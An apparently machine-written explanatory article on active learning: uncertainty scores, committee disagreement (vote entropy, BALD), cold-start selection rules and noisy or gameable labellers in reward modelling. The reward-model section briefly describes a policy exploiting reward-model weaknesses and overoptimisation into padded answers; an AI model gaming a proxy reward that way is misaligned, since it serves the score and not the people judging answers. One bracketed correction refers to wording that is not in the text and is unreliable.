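# Combining selection methods in active learning when labels are few, noisy or exploitable

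## What is active learning, and what does it assume about the labeller?

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses which examples people label. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, such as emails with a spam mark or scans with a diagnosis. Raw examples tend to be cheap to collect but expensive to label. Marking every phoneme in one minute of recorded speech can take nearly seven hours, as Settles (2009) notes in *Active Learning Literature Survey*. If a model learns more from some examples than from others, labelling those first should give the same accuracy for less money.

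Papers call whoever supplies the labels the "oracle", which can be a person, a crowd or another model. "Labeller" is the better word because it doesn't imply that the answers are right.

No single method of choosing examples to label works everywhere, so researchers combine several. They first used these combinations to classify documents and images, and now also use them to collect the human judgements that train chatbots. Those labels are opinions, and a model can exploit errors in them during training.

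Many people who work with text still find labelled data scarce, despite large language models. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 of them around the start of 2025. Of the 138 who had ever run short of labelled data, 94% agreed that the lack of it was still a limiting factor, and only 30% thought that machine-generated training data would solve the problem for their own tasks. The sample leans towards people who believe in active learning, since the team wrote personally to 601 people who had co-authored papers on it, and models have improved a lot since the survey.

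### The loop

In the usual setting there is a large pool of unlabelled examples and a label budget, the total number of labels that the project can buy. The procedure goes like this:

1. The labeller labels a small seed set, often a random one.
2. A model trains on the labels so far.
3. A selection rule gives every example in the pool a score. Papers also write "heuristic", "query strategy" or "acquisition function" for this.
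4. The labeller labels the examples with the best scores, one at a time or in a batch, and they move from the pool to the training set.
5. The model trains again, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

A real example is *ALTO* (2026), a collection of texts on online gender-based violence in Arabic, French and Swahili. A clustering method picked a varied first batch of 50 to 100 texts per language. Later batches also favoured texts for which the current model's predictions were uncertain, and each language ended up with roughly a thousand labels. Many studies use far fewer labels, and a "low budget" usually means between one label per class and a few dozen.

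Active learning methods are compared with random sampling, which needs no design. A method's label saving is how many fewer labels it needs than random sampling to reach the same performance, as a share of the labels random sampling needs. Settles gives an example with two overlapping clouds of 400 points, where a classifier with 30 random labels gets 70% of the remaining points right and one with 30 chosen labels gets 90%. That gap is weak evidence for active learning because the 70% looks like an unlucky draw. The best possible line through those clouds is right about 97.7% of the time, and 30 random labels normally get close to it.

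[Correction to the sentence above: the words about a pronoun are a drafting slip of mine. It should read: "That gap deserves little weight: the best possible line through those clouds is right about 97.7% of the time, and thirty random labels normally get close to it, so the 70% looks like an unlucky draw."]

Settles's other example is more reliable, with results averaged over ten splits of the data. In telling baseball posts from hockey posts, a model trained on 30 chosen labels had an accuracy of 0.810, compared with 0.730 for one trained on 30 random labels.

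### Scoring uncertainty

Uncertainty selection requests labels for the examples on which the current model is unsure. It was the most common choice in the 33 recent annotation projects that Romberg and colleagues examined. Three formulas dominate, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier, 2019) presents them together. In these formulas, p₁ is the probability of the most likely class, p₂ is the probability of the next most likely, and so on.

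- Least confidence: 1 − p₁. The largest value wins.
- Margin: p₁ − p₂. The smallest value wins.
- Entropy: −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The largest value wins.

With two classes, all three put the pool in the same order, since each favours a probability near 0.5. With three classes they can part ways completely. Take three news articles:

| Article | Politics | Business | Sport | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
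|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.52 | **0.01** | 0.857 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | **0.55** | 0.05 | 1.010 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | **1.040** |

Margin picks A, where politics and business are nearly tied and sport hardly matters. Least confidence picks B, whose top probability is the lowest. Entropy picks C, because the probability outside the top class is spread evenly over the other two. Comparisons of margin and entropy have had mixed results, but margin seems the natural choice if only the final class matters, and entropy if the probabilities have to be good.

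All three formulas treat the model's probabilities as accurate. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) points out that a biased seed set may distort those probabilities, and a model trained on ten labels has had little data to correct them.

### Why near-duplicates waste labels

Retraining after every label is slow, so most projects request labels in batches. Filling a batch with the highest-ranked examples can waste labels on near-duplicates. If the model's prediction for a blurry image of a 7 is uncertain, its predictions for near-copies of that image will be uncertain too. The copies will all rank highly, but once one is labelled, labelling another adds almost no information.

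Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, deliberately made the problem severe by tripling a set of handwritten digits, copying each image twice and adding slight noise. They then requested labels ten at a time, choosing images by a score based on disagreement between random variants of one network. Random sampling did better than this score. On the ordinary digits, the same score needed a median of 120 labels to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 90 for a version that scored the batch as a whole.

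Diversity selection chooses examples that differ from one another or that together represent the pool. Similarly, a pollster who can visit ten towns would avoid choosing ten suburbs of one city. Many diversity rules need no trained classifier, so they can work from the first label. But they also use labels on examples that the model already gets right.

### Two meanings of "ensemble"

A committee is a set of models trained on the same task, and it selects examples whose labels the models disagree about. A rule ensemble is a set of selection rules plus a procedure that combines their choices. Researchers use "ensemble" for both, which causes a good deal of confusion because the two treat disagreement in opposite ways. Unlike a committee, a rule ensemble that works by voting selects the examples its members agree on. If margin, least confidence and entropy each get one vote on the articles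 above, the result is a three-way tie.

*Active Learning Surveys & Benchmarks* (2018) observes that different selection methods favour different examples. Combining methods might therefore pick up examples that a single method would miss. The notes also report finding no successful attempt, as of 2018, to combine methods when selecting examples in batches.

### Uncertainty that labels can remove

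Suppose a model predicts the class of each new example from its labelled neighbours. One example has a positive and a negative neighbour, and another has ten of each. Both get a probability of 0.5, so the three formulas give them the same score. Yet a few more labels could easily settle the first case, while in the second the classes seem to mix.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more labels can reduce it, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the labels themselves. Nguyen and colleagues measure both by how strongly a hypothesis that still fits the data could favour each class. Epistemic uncertainty is high when both classes could be strongly favoured, and aleatoric uncertainty is high when neither could.

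For k positive and k negative neighbours, their definition reduces to solving (1 − d²)ᵏ = d, where d is the epistemic uncertainty and 1 − d the aleatoric. With one neighbour of each kind, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.62 and the aleatoric 0.38, and with ten of each they are 0.33 and 0.67. Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that the epistemic part should guide which labels to request, and call their experimental results "promising".

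Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) that whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the problem is described. Recording more features of each example may separate two overlapping classes, but the model then needs more data to learn the separation. *JUCAL* (2026) therefore recommends collecting more labels when epistemic uncertainty dominates, and suggests measuring more features when aleatoric uncertainty does.

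*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) raises a deeper objection. Suppose all the available data come from one hospital, where the labels are coin flips, while a single hidden fact fixes every label at a second hospital. One label from the second hospital would reveal all the others there, but even a million from the first would not help predict them. This uncertainty is epistemic, yet whether data can reduce it depends on where the data come from. In active learning, therefore, no selection rule can remove uncertainty if the pool lacks the examples that would resolve it.

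### The labeller on paper and in practice

Classical active learning assumes that the labeller is never wrong, always answers, works alone, and charges either nothing or the same price for every label. Donmez and Carbonell (2008) identified these assumptions in *Proactive learning* and proposed a method of the same name that drops all four. It chooses the example and the labeller together to maximise expected value within a fixed budget. On several datasets, it usually beat methods that relied on a single imperfect labeller.

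These assumptions fail in ordinary work. Labellers get tired, and *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a system that takes their mood and fatigue into account. Someone sorting web pages about basketball may not know how to label a page that sells basketball jerseys. Crowd workers differ in skill and price, and *Cost-Accuracy Aware Adaptive Labeling for Active Learning* (2021) notes that the relation between pay and quality varies with the task and the time. A method can therefore reduce the number of labels needed without saving money, if the examples it picks take longer to label.

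Active learning probably makes the first failure worse, because uncertainty selection picks examples near the border between classes, and people often find those hard too. In the survey by Romberg and colleagues, users of active learning named hard cases as their biggest obstacle, followed by having several annotators involved.

Active learning also assumes that nobody has a stake in the labeller's mistakes, though Donmez and Carbonell's list leaves this out. The assumption matters a great deal for reward models, though hardly at all for sorting hockey posts.

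### From labels to comparisons

A reward model is trained on human comparisons to score another model's outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. People often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The person's preference for the second answer is one label.

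The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

With rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.73. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged because it depends only on the difference between them. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure.

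Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the actual choice: 0.31 if the labeller picks A here, and 1.31 if they pick B. Picking B also shifts the reward difference about 2.7 times as much as picking A, so if the labeller picked B by mistake, the wrong label affects training more than the right one would have.

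*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still uses this recipe. It starts from a large language model, adds a layer that outputs a single number, and trains for one pass through the human comparisons. Longer training gave worse results.

The reward model then helps to train a policy, the model that writes the answers. Training raises the policy's average reward minus a penalty, τ × KL. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

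A noisy labeller makes errors whether or not anyone is trying to cause them, like a tired annotator who clicks the wrong button. A gameable labeller makes errors that are systematic enough for a person or an optimised model to benefit from them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists examples of both, from plain mistakes to a preference for longer answers and for fluent wrong ones. Extra labels help when errors are independent. For example, if three labellers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. But if all three mistake length for quality, they will agree on the wrong answer.

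Real preference data seem to contain a lot of systematic error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two datasets was biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This kind of bias becomes dangerous once training rewards a policy for finding it, which can happen without anyone intending it.

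Overoptimisation occurs when a proxy score is raised so far that the quality it stands for falls. For example, if a reward model has learned to favour length, moderate training may produce fuller answers, but further training produces padding that makes the answers worse while still raising their score.

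## How does a committee of models decide what to label?

A committee requests labels for the examples on which its members disagree most. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed this rule in *Query by Committee* (1992) and studied it on problems simple enough to calculate how much each label helps.

The simplest is a guessing game. The learner has to find a secret number between 0 and 1, and can ask whether any other number is higher or lower. After a few answers, the secret number must lie between the closest number known to be below it and the closest known to be above. This interval is the version space, the set of models that fit every label so far. (Each possible secret number counts as a model here.)

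A question about the interval's midpoint gives one bit of information, because either answer halves the interval. A question about a number outside the interval adds nothing, because the answer is already known. Random questions fall inside the interval less often as it shrinks. After ten random questions the interval's average length is 1/6, compared with 1/1024 after ten midpoint questions.

For most models, the version space has too complicated a shape to find its middle. Seung and colleagues therefore draw several models from it at random and look for an example that half of them label positive and half negative. Getting that example labeled then rules out roughly half of the version space.

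### The proof and its conditions

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, turned the idea into a procedure that they could analyse:

1. Draw an unlabelled example at random.
2. Draw two models at random from the version space and compare their predictions.
3. If the predictions match, discard the example. If they differ, request the label and rule out every model that contradicts it.
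4. Stop after a long enough run of discarded examples.

Suppose an example splits the version space into shares F and 1 − F. Two random models then disagree with probability 2F(1 − F), and the label provides −F log₂ F − (1 − F) log₂(1 − F) bits. An example with an even split is selected for labeling half the time, and its label gives 1 bit. One with a 99-to-1 split is selected only 2% of the time, but skipping it loses little because its label would give only 0.08 bits. In the guessing game, this procedure gains 0.84 bits per label on average, and ten labels leave an interval of about 0.006.

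A learner can gain a full bit of information from every question and still never get its error below a fixed level. This would happen if it had to find two secret numbers, with each question about one of them, and kept halving the interval for the first without ever asking about the second. The procedure of Freund and colleagues avoids this because it filters examples that arrive at random, so questions about the second number keep turning up and the two models keep disagreeing on them.

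Freund and colleagues proved that if each requested label provides at least a fixed amount of information on average, the error falls exponentially with the number of labels. If the examples to label are chosen at random, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of labels. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many labels with random selection, but only a roughly constant number of extra labels with active selection.

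The size of that constant depends on the problem. For one idealised geometric problem, Freund and colleagues showed that each label provides more than 0.672 bits of information in any number of dimensions. For ordinary linear classifiers, the amount they could guarantee shrinks exponentially with the number of input features, d. With uniformly distributed data it is 0.672 × α⁵ᵈ bits, where α is below 1 and depends on how far an initial round of random labels has narrowed the options. Ten features and an α of 0.9 give about 0.003 bits per label. A guarantee that small is close to useless, though the real gain may be much larger.

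Simulations by Seung and colleagues suggest that a committee may help little when the labeling budget is small. While labels were few relative to the number of weights in a linear classifier, a committee of two had almost the same error as random sampling. The exponential advantage appeared only with more labels, and bigger committees barely helped.

The proof also assumes that every label is correct. In the guessing game, one wrong answer permanently removes the secret number from the interval, so every later halving narrows the search to the wrong place. Freund and colleagues left noisy labels as an open problem.

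### Three formulas for disagreement

When labels can be wrong, a label makes some models less probable but rules none of them out. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (1999), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers*, therefore drew committee members according to how probable each model was, given the labels so far. They scored disagreement by vote entropy. If V(c) of the k members vote for class c,

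vote entropy = −Σ (V(c)/k) log₂ (V(c)/k).

They used it to train a model that marks words as nouns, verbs and so on. Even a committee of two, with no settings to tune, needed far fewer labels than training on all the text in order.

Votes throw away the members' probabilities. The score that McCallum and Nigam (1998), in *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, introduced keeps them. It takes the KL divergence of each member's prediction pᵢ from the committee's average prediction p̄, and averages the results:

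committee KL = (1/k) Σᵢ Σ_c pᵢ(c) log₂ (pᵢ(c)/p̄(c)).

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, started from a different question: how much would this label reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters? A direct answer means updating the model for every possible label of every example. But information is symmetric, so what the label would reveal about the parameters equals what the parameters would reveal about the label. This gives a score that needs only predictions:

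BALD = H(p̄) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(pᵢ),

where H is entropy. BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, and papers also call it the mutual-information score. Houlsby and colleagues applied it to human preferences too, by treating each pair of items as one example with two possible labels.

BALD and committee KL are the same quantity, as Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write out. Both differ from the entropy of the average prediction. Here are two examples, with each member's probability that the label is positive:

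| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average of the members' entropies | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| BALD | **0 bits** | **0.53 bits** |

All four members give the first example a 50% chance of being positive, so its label could not favour one member over another. For the second example, a positive label would raise the combined probability of the first two members from 50% to 90%. Uncertainty selection based on the average prediction scores both examples the same.

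Some published committees have this problem. *Applying LLMs to Active Learning* (Zhang and Takada, 2025) describes a "query by committee" of four classifiers but computes its "voting entropy" from their averaged probabilities. This is ordinary entropy, which gives both examples above the same score.

Vote entropy and BALD can also part ways. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan imagine a machine that flips coins of different colours, where a model has to predict heads or tails for each colour. The table adds BALD to their example:

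| Colour | Members' probabilities of heads | Vote entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Blue | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | **1** | 0.007 |
| Green | 0.48, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.81 | **0.12** |

Vote entropy favours blue because its votes are tied. But all the estimates for blue are so close to 0.5 that one more flip would do little to show which member is right, and a wrong guess about blue would reduce accuracy only slightly. BALD therefore seems the better guide here. However, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found in experiments that active learning benefited most from a measure that, much like voting, counts only disagreement about the most likely class.

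BALD also brings back the problem of the two secret numbers. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that BALD rewards information about the parameters, whether or not they matter for the inputs the model will face. Taking the top scores from a pool removes the random filter that protected the 1997 procedure. McCallum and Nigam partly remedied this by favouring documents that resemble many others. Their improved method needed less than two-thirds as many labels as earlier committee methods.

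### Building the committee

Nobody can draw random models from the version space of a large neural network, so researchers produce variety in other ways.

- **Bagging** trains each member on a random resample of the labelled examples, drawn with replacement.
- **Random initialisation** trains every member on the same labels but from different starting weights. A group of neural networks trained like this is a deep ensemble.
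- **Dropout at prediction time** needs only one network. Each prediction switches off a random set of its units, so repeated predictions differ, and each counts as a member's vote.
- **Different designs** give each member its own input features or learning algorithm.

Bagging works badly when labels are very few. With ten classes and one label for each, a resample of ten labels has a 35% chance of missing any given class. Committee members then disagree largely because some were trained without any example of a class. Ding, Martín-Guerrero and colleagues (2023) warn more generally in *Active Learning in Physics* that a committee of unsuitable models can select no better than chance, or even worse.

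Dropout takes the least compute of any way to form a committee from a neural network, but the committee's members are too alike. *The power of ensembles for active learning in image classification* (Beluch, Genewein and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 dropout predictions with a deep ensemble of five networks. Both started with 500 labels from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and gained 2,000 per round, with the networks retrained from scratch each time. The deep ensemble needed 7,053 labels to reach 85% accuracy, and dropout needed 9,888. An ensemble of only three networks also did better than dropout with many more predictions.

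Beluch and colleagues then removed the differences one at a time. Showing every network the training images in the same order had almost no effect. Giving all five the same starting weights clearly hurt the ensemble's performance, and shrinking the networks to match the units that dropout leaves active lowered it to about dropout's level.

Beluch and colleagues also tried selecting by epistemic uncertainty alone, which should work better if more labels can reduce only that part of the uncertainty, but it didn't. This is weak evidence against the conjecture of Nguyen and colleagues that epistemic uncertainty should guide selection. The test used dropout, which produces committee members that are too alike to estimate epistemic uncertainty well.

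The study provides little evidence about small budgets. On handwritten digits, the deep ensemble and dropout both gained about 4 percentage points over random sampling on average, but this average excludes results with 100 or fewer labels (ten per class), which varied too much.

### Committees made from one pretrained model

In 2018, Beluch and colleagues trained five networks from scratch for most of their experiments. Few people can do that with a large language model. The usual substitute is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. Several adapters on the same frozen model form a committee that takes less compute to train than several full models. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses such a committee to select training data, and *Epistemic Uncertainty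 for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) computes BALD across adapters for each word or word fragment that a model generates.

These committee members have nearly everything in common, which limits how much they disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models together for part of their training and then separately. The longer the shared part, the less the models disagreed afterwards, and the decline followed a power law. Adapters share all of the pretraining, so they are close to the worst case for disagreement.

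Disagreement cannot reveal an error that every member makes. If all the adapters inherit the same wrong prediction from the frozen model, BALD is zero and the committee never selects the example whose label would correct it. Ensembles of reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model have the same problem.

In the public model families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, disagreement between models falls by roughly 24% to 37% with each tenfold increase in model size. The error that the models share falls even faster, so disagreement accounts for a growing fraction of their error. This is encouraging for committees of large models with separate training histories. But the study measured text prediction, and a score that tracks error well on average may still pick poor examples to label.

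### Better selection or better prediction?

A committee usually predicts better than its members do alone, because averaging cancels some of their separate errors. Researchers can easily mistake this improvement for a benefit of how the committee selects examples to label.

Osborne and Baldridge (2004), in *Ensemble-based Active Learning for Parse Selection*, showed how large this effect can be. Their task was to pick the right grammatical analysis of a sentence from those that a grammar allows, 58 on average. They built three models with different input features. Each was right about 75% of the time when trained on all the data, and the combination was right 78% of the time. They measured labelling cost by the number of decisions an annotator has to make:

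| Final model | Training sentences | Cost of 70% accuracy | Cost of 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Random | 3,700 | 13,000 |
| Single | Selected | 2,600 | 7,700 |
| Committee | Random | 1,990 | 8,300 |
| Committee | Selected | 1,300 | 3,450 |

The committee trained on random sentences needs less labelling to reach 70% accuracy than the single model trained on selected sentences, but slightly more to reach 75%. At the lower target, the bottom row shows a 65% saving over the top row, and switching to the committee while keeping random sentences achieves about 70% of that saving. Compared with random sampling using the same committee, selection saves 35% at the lower target and 58% at the higher one, so selection helps, and its benefit grows with the budget.

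Osborne and Baldridge also trained the committee on sentences chosen by the single model, which worked less well than letting the committee choose. The committee chose better using the plain entropy of its combined prediction than using disagreement among its members. It needed 6,410 decisions to reach 77% accuracy with plain entropy and 6,780 with vote entropy, and committee KL did no better than vote entropy. One likely reason is that every sentence in the data had a single preferred analysis, which left little aleatoric uncertainty (randomness in the labels) for a disagreement score to filter out.

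The same confound runs through the results of Beluch and colleagues. These are the labels needed for 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Final model | Random labels | Selected labels | Label saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 13,300 | 9,959 | 25% |
| Dropout | 13,248 | 9,888 | 25% |
| Five networks | 9,613 | 7,053 | 27% |

Beluch and colleagues report that their deep ensemble needed 29% fewer labels than a single network with uncertainty selection. But five networks trained on randomly selected examples also needed slightly fewer labels than that single network. Compared with random selection using the same number of networks, each method needed about a quarter fewer labels.

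To separate the two effects, they trained the dropout network on images that the deep ensemble had selected, and the deep ensemble on images that dropout had selected. In both cases, accuracy depended mainly on which method had chosen the images, so the ensemble did choose better ones. This test used a smaller network than the one in the table, which may be why the table shows so little difference.

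A fair comparison has to train the same final model on every labeled set, including the one chosen by random sampling. If that model is a committee, random sampling has to be tested with the committee too. The seed set, pool, batch size and training procedure also have to match, and the results need averaging over several runs.

The unit used to measure labeling effort also has to match the work involved. When Osborne and Baldridge picked the sentences with the most possible analyses, they needed 28% fewer sentences than random sampling to reach 70% accuracy, but those sentences were harder to label, and the number of decisions rose by 17%.

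Holding the final model fixed leaves out the common situation where a project keeps its labels for years and replaces the model several times. Osborne and Baldridge left open whether examples chosen for an old model would still train its successor better than randomly chosen ones.

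## Which selection rules work when there are very few labels?

With only a few labels per class, the best rules usually pick typical examples from different parts of the pool. Uncertainty selection often does worse than random sampling at this stage. This cold-start problem arises because uncertainty selection depends on a trained model, and a model trained on ten labels can make wrong predictions with high confidence.

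Suppose a pool has 1,000 examples with one feature each. For 600 of them, the feature is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the label is negative below 5 and positive above. The other 400 (the far group) have values close to 20 and are all negative. The seed set has a negative example at 2 and a positive one at 8. The model puts a cut halfway between neighbouring labelled examples whose labels differ, and its confidence grows with distance from the nearest cut.

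The first cut is at 5, so the model predicts with its highest confidence that the far group is positive. Margin selection picks the example nearest the cut, so it would label all of the first 600 examples before reaching the far group. Until then, accuracy stays at about 60%. A single label from the far group would add another cut and correct all 400 predictions. Ten random labels have only a 0.6% chance of missing that group.

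Better uncertainty estimates may not be enough to make uncertainty selection work with very few labels. In *Active Learning on a Budget*, Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) trained a network on all the labels in CIFAR-10 and used its margins to choose examples for a second network, which started with ten labels and gained ten per round. This did even worse than ordinary uncertainty selection. Examples near the border between classes seem to be bad first choices, even when the border is in the right place. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that ordinary uncertainty selection did less harm because its unreliable scores made its choices more random.

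### Why typical examples should come first

Hacohen and colleagues explain the reversal with a pool that has an easy region and a hard one. The easy region holds a share p of the data, and a label in the hard region teaches the model only α times as much. If E(m) is the error after m labels, then with m₁ labels in the easy region and m₂ in the hard one,

total error = p·E(m₁) + (1 − p)·E(α·m₂).

In the example, p = 0.8, α = 0.1 and E(m) = e^−m. The first label in the easy region reduces the error 40 times as fast as the first in the hard region, since 0.8 is 40 times 0.2 × 0.1. But additional labels in the easy region soon help much less. If labels follow the proportions of the pool, a label in either region reduces the error equally fast when e^(−0.78m) = 0.025, or m ≈ 4.7. At m = 10, a label in the hard region reduces the error about 61 times as fast as one in the easy region.

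The switch comes later for a model that learns more slowly. If each label had a twentieth of the effect, the switch would come at about 95 labels. The argument also assumes that the model learns the two regions separately and that its error eventually falls to zero, which noisy labels would prevent. It is therefore a good reason to expect a reversal, but a project can't use it to decide when to switch.

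TypiClust, the rule that Hacohen and colleagues built on this idea, uses dense parts of the pool as a stand-in for the easy region:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled pool with a self-supervised task, which needs no labels, such as matching two crops of the same photograph. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and similar images tend to get similar features.
2. Divide the pool into as many clusters as there are existing labels plus labels in the next batch. This leaves enough clusters without a label to fill the batch.
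3. Take the largest clusters without a label, and pick the most typical example from each: the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

A training method that also learns from unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten labels chosen by TypiClust. Hacohen and colleagues report this as a 39.4% improvement over random selection. Part of the gain comes from covering more classes, since ten random images miss about 3.5 of the ten classes on average. But TypiClust also clearly beat a random sample with the same number of images from every class. Picking a random image from each cluster, or picking typical images without clustering, did worse than TypiClust.

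TypiClust falls behind when the labeling budget is large. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) reversed its rule by picking the least typical example each time, which beat random sampling once labels were plentiful.

### Core-set selection and its outliers

*Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) proposes core-set selection, which is meant to leave no example far from a labelled one. It usually works by repeatedly picking the example whose nearest labelled neighbour is furthest away. In the pool above, it would pick from the far group first. But if the pool also contained one corrupted example at 60, core-set selection would pick that first, and ten widely scattered odd examples would take the first ten labels.

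Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, explain why this hurts most when labels are few. They consider a classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled example, and draw a ball of radius δ around each example. Coverage is the share of the data within δ of a labelled example. Purity is the share of examples whose ball contains only one class. Then

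error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity).

With 70% coverage and 95% purity, for example, the error is at most 35%. Core-set requires full coverage and minimizes δ. With five labels, the balls must be very large to reach every outlier, so they mix classes, purity drops sharply and the bound becomes useless.

Yehuda and colleagues propose ProbCover, which fixes δ and aims to cover as much of the pool as possible. It picks the example with the most uncovered neighbours within δ, marks them as covered, and repeats. This is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage. In the pool above with δ = 2, the seed examples cover everything from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10. Labelling an example at 5 would cover 120 more examples, labelling one in the far group would cover 400, and labelling the corrupted example would cover only itself.

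ProbCover sets its radius δ without labels by clustering the pool, treating the clusters as classes, and taking the largest radius that keeps 95% of the balls pure. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (Bae, Noh and Sutherland, 2024) found that this method often fails and that accuracy depends heavily on δ. One reason is that an example at a distance of 0.99δ counts as fully covered, while one at 1.01δ counts as not covered at all.

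Their rule, MaxHerding, replaces the sharp edge with a similarity k that fades with distance d, usually k = e^(−d²/2σ²). With σ = 1, an example at distance 0.5 is 88% covered and one at distance 2 is 14% covered. MaxHerding picks whichever example adds most to

coverage(L) = average over the pool of the highest k between each example and any member of L,

where L is the labelled set. Changing σ made almost no difference to accuracy on CIFAR-10. In an illustration with 80% of the data in one cluster and 20% in another, both rules first pick the middle of the large cluster. ProbCover then picks another example from the same cluster, just outside the first ball, while MaxHerding moves to the small cluster.

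Core-set tends to select outliers, which can be useful when some classes are rare. Bae and colleagues found that core-set generally beat random sampling on versions of the image sets with very unequal class sizes, but not on the balanced versions. MaxHerding did better than core-set on both.

### BADGE and Uncertainty Herding

Because coverage rules ignore what the model has learned, two well-known rules try to combine coverage or diversity with uncertainty in one formula.

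BADGE, from Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, looks at how much each example would change the model. Training moves a network's weights along the gradient of its loss, so a larger gradient means a larger change. The gradient depends on the unknown label, so BADGE substitutes the model's own prediction, ŷ. For the last layer, the part of the gradient that belongs to class i is

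gᵢ = (pᵢ − 1[i = ŷ])·h,

where h is the example's features inside the network and 1[i = ŷ] is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. With two classes, the whole vector has length 0.71 times that of h if the model gives its prediction a probability of 0.5, but only 0.014 times if the probability is 0.99.

BADGE then fills the batch by k-means++ seeding. It draws each new example with probability proportional to the squared distance between its vector and the nearest vector already in the batch. Confident examples all have vectors close to zero, so once the batch contains one of them, BADGE is unlikely to draw the others. Near-duplicates have almost the same vector, so they rarely end up in the same batch.

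In one of Ash and colleagues' runs, core-set selection did better at first and uncertainty selection did better later, while BADGE did about as well as whichever was ahead. But every run started with 100 randomly chosen labeled examples, so the results leave out most of the cold start. BADGE also takes its features from the network being trained, and these mean little when the network has trained on only ten examples.

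Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, start from MaxHerding instead and weight each example in the pool by the model's uncertainty about it, U(x):

uncertainty coverage(L) = average over the pool of U(x) × the highest k between x and any member of L.

The rule next selects the example that raises this average most. Two settings adjust automatically as labels arrive, gradually shifting the rule from coverage towards uncertainty.

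The temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, so a high temperature pulls the probabilities closer together. Suppose the model gives one example a 50% chance of being positive and another 88%, and U is one minus the margin. The weights are then 1 and 0.24. A temperature of 10 changes the 88% to 55% and the weights to 1 and 0.90, which makes selection nearly the same as plain coverage. Uncertainty Herding sets aside some of the labels and picks the temperature at which the model's probabilities best match them. That temperature is usually high while the model is poor, so the far group in the earlier example would keep almost its full weight. With ten labels the estimate must be rough, since only a few can be set aside.

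The radius σ is the smallest distance between any two labelled examples, so it shrinks as labels accumulate. Once σ is very small, each example covers only itself, and the rule just picks the most uncertain examples.

Bae and colleagues compared the rules on several image sets. These are the average gains over random sampling on CIFAR-10, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Rule | Low budget | Middle | High |
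|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −1.8 | −1.6 | 2.2 |
| Margin | −0.4 | −0.1 | 2.5 |
| BADGE | −0.5 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Core-set | −2.7 | −13 | −10 |
| TypiClust | 3.7 | 4.9 | −0.8 |
| MaxHerding | 5.0 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Uncertainty Herding | **5.5** | **7.8** | **3.0** |

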